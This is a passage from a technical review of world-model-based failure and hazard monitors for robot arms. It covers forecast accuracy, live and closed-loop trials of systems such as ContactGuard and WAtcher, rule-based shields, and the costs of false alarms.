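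Later world models estimate success rates more accurately. In *DreamTrue* (2026), training on altered actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points over 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The baseline model often showed completed tasks after failed grasps, especially for weak policies. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a model trained on robots' undirected play instead of demonstrations, whose estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with real success rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies on real robots with a model that also learns how failures unfold.

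These numbers are limited evidence that world models are useful for monitoring. Correlation ignores constant errors, so a world model that overestimated every policy's success rate by 20 points would still have a correlation of 1. Researchers often care mainly about ranking policies. *WorldEval* (2025), for example, uses correlation and a ranking measure to compare its estimates with more than 1,000 real trials. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* describes such estimates as useful for ranking even when they don't match the real success rates.

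A world model can estimate a robot's success rate correctly and still mispredict many individual runs. Suppose 50 of 100 runs fail, and the model predicts success for 25 of the failed runs and failure for 25 of the successful ones. Its estimated success rate is still 50%, but it misses half the failures. To evaluate a failure monitor, researchers have to compare each forecast with the outcome of the same run.

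### Does a one-second forecast avoid these errors?

A developer could reply that monitors need to forecast about a second ahead, not two minutes, and can learn from the failures of the robot they monitor. WorldOracle partly supports the argument about time, since GE-Sim 2.0's overall score was 86 for the first ten seconds and 63 for two minutes. But the benchmark's shortest period is ten seconds, which is still much longer than most action chunks.

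Much shorter forecasts can contain the same kind of error. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, tested 16-frame forecasts of simulated grasping. About half the clips were related to failures. They tracked points on the object and the gripper and measured how far, on average, the forecast points were from their true positions. For comparison, they used a "forecast" that repeats the first image. The table shows errors in pixels for three models, as released and after training on simulated successes and failures.

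| Forecast | Object error | Gripper error |
|---|---|---|
| First image repeated | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano, released / trained | 9.1 / 6.5 | 5.9 / 2.1 |
| LingBot-VA, released / trained | 9.6 / 7.1 | 9.6 / 2.3 |
| DreamDojo, released / trained | 9.6 / 11.6 | 9.5 / 7.6 |

Of the five released models tested, the best reduced the object error by only 10% compared with repeating the first image, and two had larger errors than this baseline. Cosmos 3 Nano predicted the gripper's movement fairly well but often left the object almost still, even over a short horizon.

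Wrongly predicting that an object will stay still is a different error from hallucinating a lift. It can cause a monitor to miss a hazard, such as the gripper knocking a bottle over. It can also cause a false alarm when the gripper does lift the bottle, because the prediction looks like a missed grasp.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the model predicts how two command sequences from the same opening image will differ. With $I^A$ and $I^B$ for the recorded videos and hats for the forecasts, the error is the average over all pixels of

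$$\left[(\hat{I}^B - \hat{I}^A) - (I^B - I^A)\right]^2.$$

Repeating the first image, which amounts to predicting no difference, gave an error of 6.1 on the paper's scale. The released Cosmos 3 Nano had an error of 7.4, so its predictions were less accurate than predicting no difference. Training reduced its error to 4.2. This matters for monitors because they rely on the forecast changing correctly when the policy proposes a different action chunk.

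The argument about learning from failures has better support. Training reduced the object error of Cosmos 3 Nano by 28%, and by 35% on objects not included in that training. Most of the improvement came from the new data, and the rest came from training objectives that emphasise contact areas and track points on objects' surfaces. In a separate experiment, adding failed contacts with a closed gripper to a training set of successful holds reduced the object error on such contacts by 18%.

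Still, training on failures doesn't help every model or every kind of prediction. DreamDojo's object error rose from 9.6 to 11.6 pixels after training. For Cosmos 3 Nano, adding the failed contacts slightly increased the error on objects that the gripper was holding securely. On real failure videos, Zhao and colleagues measured only image quality, which improved a little, so the improvement in predicted object motion has been shown only in simulation.

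A repair may also miss failures that its training didn't include. When Xu and colleagues left tilted-wrist attempts out of CureWM's training, the share of tilted-wrist failures scored as successes rose from 58% to 70% in one test group. Leaving out weak grips did less harm, as the share of weak-grip failures scored as successes still fell from 60% to between 24% and 40%. On the real arm, a repair trained on cups didn't help with picking up cubes, but one trained on cubes did.

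A small monitor trained on one robot may do better than these general video models. ContactGuard's results for pencils and cups are good evidence that a short forecast can contain useful information about failure. They don't show that the forecast depicts the outcome correctly, because a classifier can learn which slightly wrong latents tend to precede a miss.

Short forecasts also miss slow consequences, a limit that Xu and colleagues acknowledge for their own forecasts of 16 commands or frames.

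The most relevant test for a monitor would use one-second forecasts of a policy's own attempts on a real robot, starting just before contact, and report the results for failures and successes separately. It would also need many failures. The raters judged none of CureWM's 15 forecasts of failed attempts to be successful, but with so few attempts, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% of failures are forecast as successes would take about 300 failed attempts with no such error, at the same confidence level.

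## Live and closed-loop trials: does the warning prevent harm?

Researchers need closed-loop tests to learn whether warnings prevent harm, because a robot can't react to alarms in a replay. In a closed-loop test, the monitor's decisions change what the robot does, either on real hardware or in a simulator.

### What a stop can achieve

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured the value of acting on an alarm. They repeatedly reset a simulated robot to the same moment and compared different responses, running about 128,000 continuations in all. None of the monitors they tested uses a world model, but any alarm raises the question of whether acting on it helps.

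In one group of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a moment from which the policy had at least an even chance of completing the task by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a fixed recovery routine, in which it freezes, lets go of any object it is holding and draws back. In the other 32 runs, even a perfectly timed alarm would have left less than an even chance of success. The routine could also do harm. With a deliberately weakened policy, 51 of 87 failed runs contained a moment with at least an even chance of success if the policy carried on, but only 41 did if the robot used the routine.

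A monitor can also reduce hazards simply by making the robot do less. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports spills, successes and stalls separately for a test in which a real arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets. A stall meant that nothing spilled but the bag stayed on the table. Counting only spills would have made the stalls look as safe as the successes.

A useful control for this effect is to stop the robot at random, as often as the monitor does. If a monitor rejects 30% of all action chunks and 35% of the hazardous ones, it is only slightly better than random rejection at the same rate, which would stop about 30% of the hazardous chunks.

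Beating random stops is not enough to show that a monitor helps, so a trial also needs to compare it with leaving the robot alone. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared monitors with random alarms at the same rate, using the total cost of completing a task. The real monitors did better than random alarms in 5 of 15 comparisons, but none clearly beat leaving the robot alone in any of the 15. A monitor whose scores the researchers had deliberately reversed also beat random alarms in all four settings where they tested it.

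### ContactGuard: pausing to reveal the outcome

Zheng and colleagues ran ContactGuard live on a two-armed robot with three cameras. The monitor searches the policy's upcoming commands for the one that will close the gripper. When that command is at most 15 control steps away, or half a second, the world model forecasts 30 steps ahead. A linear classifier then turns the predicted latent $\hat{z}$ into a probability of failure,

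$$P(\text{fail}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \hat{z} + b)}},$$

where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from the labelled attempts for that task.

When the probability exceeded the threshold, the robot paused for five seconds with its gripper open and then attempted the grasp anyway. If it had stopped instead, nobody could have checked whether the alarm was right. The design therefore measures how accurate the alarms are under live conditions but doesn't prevent any failures.

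The table shows the results for 50 attempts per task. For comparison, it includes the direct classifier, which scored the same attempts without a forecast.

| Task | ContactGuard: failures caught | ContactGuard: good attempts interrupted | Direct classifier: failures caught | Direct classifier: good attempts interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 22 of 25 (88%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
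| Box | 22 of 22 (100%) | 7 of 28 (25%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 (86%) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 15 of 22 (68%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Towel | 19 of 25 (76%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 13 of 25 (52%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |

Across all four tasks, ContactGuard caught 82 of 94 failures and interrupted 13 of 106 good attempts. The direct classifier caught 66 failures and interrupted 20 good attempts. ContactGuard with only one camera caught 73 and interrupted 12, so the additional views helped. The figures for single tasks are uncertain: with 25 failed cup grasps, a measured rate of 88% is compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 96%.

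These results depend on where each threshold fell. The AUC doesn't depend on a single threshold, and it also separates the planned commands' contribution from the forecast's.

| Input to the linear classifier | Cup | Box | Pencil | Towel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current latent | 0.829 | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.862 |
| Current latent and planned commands | 0.875 | 0.963 | 0.833 | 0.898 |
| Predicted latent | 0.960 | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.904 |

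The predicted latent beats the current one on every task, but the planned commands account for nearly all of the gain on boxes and most of it on towels. The evidence for forecasting therefore comes mainly from cups and pencils. ContactGuard caught six more failures on towels, but the two AUCs are almost the same, so the difference probably reflects a threshold that suited the new attempts better.

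The thresholds ranged from 0.02 for boxes to 0.61 for towels, so a developer would need to set a new one for each task. Detectors designed to flag unusual situations did especially badly on boxes. Three had AUCs between 0.28 and 0.33, which means they tended to score failed grasps as more normal than successful ones.

Zheng and colleagues also kept the camera images fixed and changed only the planned commands. As described earlier, substituting a chunk from a failed attempt usually raised the predicted risk. In a harsher test, they repeated the first command for the whole second, which guarantees a failed grasp because the gripper never closes. The predicted probability of failure rose by 0.87 in one task but by only 0.02 in another. A model that didn't use the commands would have shown no change, so ContactGuard does use them, but it can't be relied on to predict the result of commands unlike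 those in its training data.

In the live trial, 86% of ContactGuard's alarms were correct, but that share was high partly because nearly half of the attempts failed. If only 5% of attempts failed and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about 27% of its alarms would be correct. The results also leave out any errors in the trigger that starts the check. ContactGuard has no recovery routine, so after a real stop, a person or another program would have to finish the task.

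### WAtcher: backing away from risky chunks

Shan and colleagues let their monitor's decisions take effect. WAtcher's policy proposes 16 commands, or about a second of motion, and its video branch produces a coarse image of the result. The judge receives this image along with the current camera images, the arm's position and the commands. It gives each command a risk score $r_k$ and the whole chunk a score $r_{\text{chunk}}$, and the highest score decides:

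$$\rho = \max(r_1, \dots, r_{16}, r_{\text{chunk}}).$$

One dangerous command is therefore enough to reject a chunk. The score for the whole chunk can catch hazards that build up gradually, such as a slipping object.

If $\rho$ stays below the threshold, the robot executes the chunk. Otherwise, in simulation, it keeps its grip and moves back a short distance towards where the last accepted chunk began. The policy then proposes a new chunk from fresh images. Three rejections in a row trigger a protective stop.

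The researchers tested this on four simulated two-armed tasks: ordering blocks by size, passing an object between the hands, hanging up a mug and stacking two blocks. The judge had trained on these tasks but not on the scenes in the test. Each table cell gives two results, first for standard scenes and then for scenes with random variations, each based on 80 runs.

| Monitor | Runs with a hazard | Successful runs |
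|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% / 27.5% | 86.3% / 78.8% |
| Random rejection | 18.8% / 25.0% | 85.0% / 77.5% |
| WAtcher without predicted images | 12.5% / 16.3% | 87.5% / 80.0% |
| ContactGuard-style monitor | 11.3% / 15.0% | 87.5% / 81.3% |
| WAtcher | 6.3% / 10.0% | 88.8% / 82.5% |
| Perfect judge | 2.5% / 3.8% | 90.0% / 85.0% |

Random rejection and the three learned monitors all rejected the same share of chunks. In standard scenes, random rejection reduced hazardous runs from 17 to 15, while WAtcher reduced them to five. Most of WAtcher's benefit therefore came from choosing the right chunks to reject. Some hazards remained even with the perfect judge, perhaps because they arose during a retreat or developed too slowly to appear within one chunk.

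### How much the predicted images add

To compare the monitors more precisely, Shan and colleagues ran a larger test with 400 runs per monitor, using the same scenes for each. Hazards occurred in 108 runs (27.0%) without a monitor, 67 (16.8%) with WAtcher's judge but no predicted images, and 43 (10.8%) with the complete system. The judge thus prevented 41 hazardous runs using only the present scene and the planned commands, and adding the predicted images prevented another 24.

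The forecast has to match the chunk under review. When the judge received the policy's default forecast, which the video branch doesn't compute for that chunk, hazards occurred in 14.8% of runs and two thirds of the forecast's benefit disappeared.

The type of hazard mattered too. Shan and colleagues compared WAtcher with a geometric collision check that was given the exact positions of all objects, information a real robot wouldn't have.

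| Monitor | Runs with an unintended contact | Runs with a dropped or fallen object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 56 |
| Geometric check | 11 | 49 |
| WAtcher | 18 | 25 |

The arm's planned positions largely determine whether it will hit something, so most contacts are predictable from geometry. They are much less useful for predicting whether an object will slip. Tests on recorded chunks showed the same pattern. Adding the predicted images to the judge's input raised balanced accuracy by 7.9 percentage points for lost support and by 2.6 for contacts.

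On four tasks that the judge had not trained on, WAtcher reduced hazardous runs from 29.8% to 17.3%, a 42% reduction, compared with 60% on the training tasks. The ContactGuard-style monitor reduced them to 21.0%. With a different world-action model, Fast-WAM-Joint, the retrained judge reduced hazardous runs from 25.8% to 11.3%.

The protection didn't reduce task success. Across 50 simulated tasks, the policy succeeded in 90.3% of runs by itself and 90.4% with the monitor. The robot can be cautious here because a rejection leads only to a short retreat before the policy tries again.

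### Staged hazards on a real arm

Shan and colleagues then moved WAtcher to a UR7e, an industrial robot arm, and adapted the judge with 258 labelled stretches of motion from this robot. They set up three hazardous scenarios with 20 layouts each and repeated every layout with each monitor. Two observers counted the hazards from video without knowing which monitor was active.

| Monitor | Runs with a hazard, out of 60 |
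|---|---|
| None | 43 |
| Collision check with a depth camera | 19 |
| WAtcher without predicted images | 13 |
| ContactGuard-style monitor | 11 |
| WAtcher | 6 |

The drop from 43 to 6 is far too large to be chance. The forecast's contribution is less certain, because 13 and 6 differ by only seven runs. But the difference is consistent with the larger simulated test, where the predicted images also reduced the remaining hazards, by about a third.

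Shan and colleagues give no result for stopping the robot at random alongside these figures. Other tests suggest that the monitor wasn't just stopping everything. In 60 runs without obstacles, it raised three false alarms, although with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 14%. On five ordinary tasks, the robot succeeded in 151 of 200 runs without the monitor and 148 of 200 with it.

Hazards would be much rarer in daily use than in these layouts, where the unmonitored robot caused a hazard in 72% of runs. The trial shows that WAtcher can prevent hazards that researchers anticipated and set up, but it can't show how often the monitor would prevent accidents that nobody had thought of.

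### Small judges and general-purpose VLMs

WAtcher's 1.7-million-parameter judge also did much better than general-purpose VLMs on a benchmark of 300 questions. In each question, the model sees the current camera images, the arm's position and a chunk of commands, and must predict whether executing the chunk will cause a hazard. The chunk is hazardous in 100 of the questions. Balanced accuracy was 94.2% for WAtcher's judge and 73.0% for GPT-6.1-Sol, the best of the ten VLMs tested this way. GPT-6-Astra reached 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 63.3%.

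This comparison greatly favours the small judge. It had trained on the labelled data, whereas the VLMs received no predicted images, hazard definitions or examples. With more information and one example per type of hazard, the best VLM reached 81.0%. Most of the collisions the VLMs missed involved commands given as joint angles for two arms. When a knife was in the scene, the VLMs tended to react to the knife and too little to the position of the person's hand.

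A fairer comparison is with the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which Shan and colleagues fine-tuned on their data. This VLM received the predicted images and a drawing of the gripper's planned path. It scored 91.1% on the 300 questions. On a larger set of 1,352 new examples, it scored 89.4% and WAtcher's judge scored 92.1%. With accuracy this close, the small judge's main advantage is that it needs far less computation.

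A pilot study in *DreamAvoid* (2026) tested one VLM, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with and without a forecast on 40 recorded attempts to plug in a charger, 22 of which had failed. When the VLM received the planned commands as joint angles in text, it predicted failure for all 22 failures but also for 17 of the 18 successes. When it received a video forecast from the DreamDojo world model, it identified 16 failures but approved the other six, and it wrongly rejected two successes. The forecast made the VLM useful for judging this task, raising its balanced accuracy from 53% to 81%.

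### Forecasts combined with fixed safety rules

Geometry predicts contacts well and forecasts help more with drops, so a robot could use both. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* describes such a system. It generates 16 action sequences. For each one, a world model forecasts latents 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds ahead. Small networks estimate each sequence's progress and its risks of colliding, getting stuck or failing, and the system ranks the sequences by these estimates.

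A separate component, called a shield, then removes every sequence that breaks any of eight fixed rules. The rules forbid, for example, hitting a mapped obstacle, exceeding a joint's limits or moving too fast to stop in time. The shield contains no learned parts, and it removes a sequence that breaks a rule however confident the forecast is. If no sequence passes, the robot stops, backs up, makes a new plan or calls a person.

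The researchers ran 600 episodes per configuration on the simulated LIBERO-10 tasks.

| Configuration | Success | Collision | Stuck | Actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Shield alone | 55% | 4% | 17% | 16% |
| Forecast ranking alone | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Forecast ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 14% |
| Random choice and shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 15% |

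Most of the reduction in collisions came from the shield. Adding forecasts lowered the collision rate only from 4% to 3%, which could easily be chance. The forecasts more clearly helped the robot get stuck less often and complete more tasks. Its success rate rose from 55% to 62%, a statistically significant gain ($p \approx 0.014$).

The complete system completed the task in 62% of runs, against 59% for forecast ranking alone, a difference the researchers acknowledge is not significant ($p \approx 0.29$). There is still good reason to keep the shield, because it reduced collisions from 9% to 3%, a difference far beyond chance with 600 runs each. Collision rate alone is not enough to compare the methods, since random choice collided less often than forecast ranking alone but completed only half as many tasks.

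A shield can protect the robot only from dangers in its model of the scene. It may miss a transparent object that the depth camera doesn't detect, or a person who reaches into the arm's path after the check. The forecast can't reliably catch these dangers either, since the collision predictor missed 14% of collisions in recorded simulated runs.

The researchers took hardware measurements of computing time, memory and power, but no physical robot carried out the tasks. On a computer suitable for mounting on a robot, a typical decision took 590 milliseconds, longer than the half second ContactGuard has before contact. The shield itself took 14 milliseconds, so the design runs it at every control step and uses a forecast ranking whenever one is ready. Nobody has yet tested how well this works on a physical arm when the rankings arrive late.

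### Choosing another action instead of stopping

A robot can also use a warning to pick a better action. In live trials, *DreamAvoid*'s system checked whether a delicate phase was approaching, such as the moment before a plug meets its socket. When one was, the system sampled eight action chunks from the policy, forecast a video for each, and executed the chunk with the highest predicted progress. It intervened this way one to three times per run.

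The test covered four real tasks with 40 runs each. The robot succeeded in 72.5% of runs when forecasts guided its choice of action chunk, compared with 48.8% for the policy alone. As a control similar to random stopping, the researchers had the robot intervene in the same way but pick one of the sampled chunks at random. It then succeeded in 45.0% of runs, so intervening helped only when the forecasts guided the choice.

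The gain varied widely by task. Success at putting a sleeve on a cup rose from 47.5% to 90.0%, while success at plugging in the charger rose only from 62.5% to 67.5%, or two more successful runs. Training the evaluator on failures and near misses as well as successful demonstrations accounted for 5.6 percentage points of the overall gain.

The trial doesn't measure hazards, and the robot executes the best available chunk even if all eight look bad. The researchers say that their results don't amount to certified collision avoidance and that the pauses can themselves create physical risks.

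Liu and colleagues ran a related control in simulation for CheckVLA, which replans when events depart from the forecast. Any extra replanning can help because it gives the policy newer images, so they compared CheckVLA with a policy that replanned at regular intervals and made almost the same number of calls, about ten per run. Regular replanning succeeded in 27.6% of runs. Using the monitor to decide when to replan raised this to 31.5%, and the full system reached 36.1%. Better timing accounts for only the first 3.9 percentage points of the gain, because the full system also has a memory and a better method of correcting its plans.

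### When a needless stop costs more than it saves

WAtcher's short retreats cost little. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated what happens when an alarm ends the attempt and someone has to reset the scene. Let $p$ be the share of runs that would fail, $d$ the share of failures caught, and $f$ the share of good runs interrupted. Let $S$ be the average cost saved by ending a failure early and $W$ the average cost of a needless stop. The monitor breaks even when $p\,d\,S = (1-p)\,f\,W$, which gives a maximum false-alarm rate of

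$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,S}{W}.$$

The researchers assumed that a typical successful run costs a tenth as much as a reset. One of their monitors raises an alarm when the gripper has made no progress for some time. In one setting, 13.7% of runs failed and the monitor caught 87.9% of those failures. Each catch saved the equivalent of 0.09 resets in running time, and each needless stop cost about 1.24 resets, including the new attempt. The break-even rate is then

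$$f^* = \frac{0.137}{0.863} \times \frac{0.879 \times 0.09}{1.24} \approx 1\%.$$

The monitor interrupted 7.25% of good runs, so using it was worse than leaving the robot alone. In the two main settings, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would be worse than no monitor if it interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of good runs.

Every failure in this study was a timeout, so a missed failure wasted time but broke nothing. If each failure also caused damage worth one reset, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the same formula gives a break-even rate of about 11%. The monitor would then be worth using at its current accuracy.

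Switching from a reset to the gentler recovery routine also cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor. Even so, no monitor clearly reduced the cost for the two strong policies. For a weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, a monitor based on the policy's internal features reduced it slightly.

### Hidden dangers and longer use

A world model can forecast only from what the sensors record. In one experiment in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot arm had to lift a pan of melting wax before it overheated. With a world model trained on ordinary colour images, the safety system failed to prevent burning in 17 of 20 trials. When the researchers added an infrared camera, the system lifted the pan in time in every trial.

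The live trials also leave out slow consequences. ContactGuard forecasts one second ahead, and WAtcher's labels cover one chunk (about a second) plus half a second in which a released object may fall.

The range of tasks is also narrow. ContactGuard's live results cover four types of grasp by one robot, with a separate classifier for each. WAtcher's closed-loop hazard tests cover eight simulated tasks and three staged scenarios on one real arm. None of these studies ran a monitor for weeks in a workplace or a home, where cameras get dirty, objects change and developers update the policy.

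Longer trials would also have to be much larger, because hazards are rare in ordinary use. Suppose a robot causes a hazard in one run out of 1,000 and a monitor halves that rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 runs with the monitor and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A single robot doing one run a minute, day and night, would need about 65 days to complete them all.
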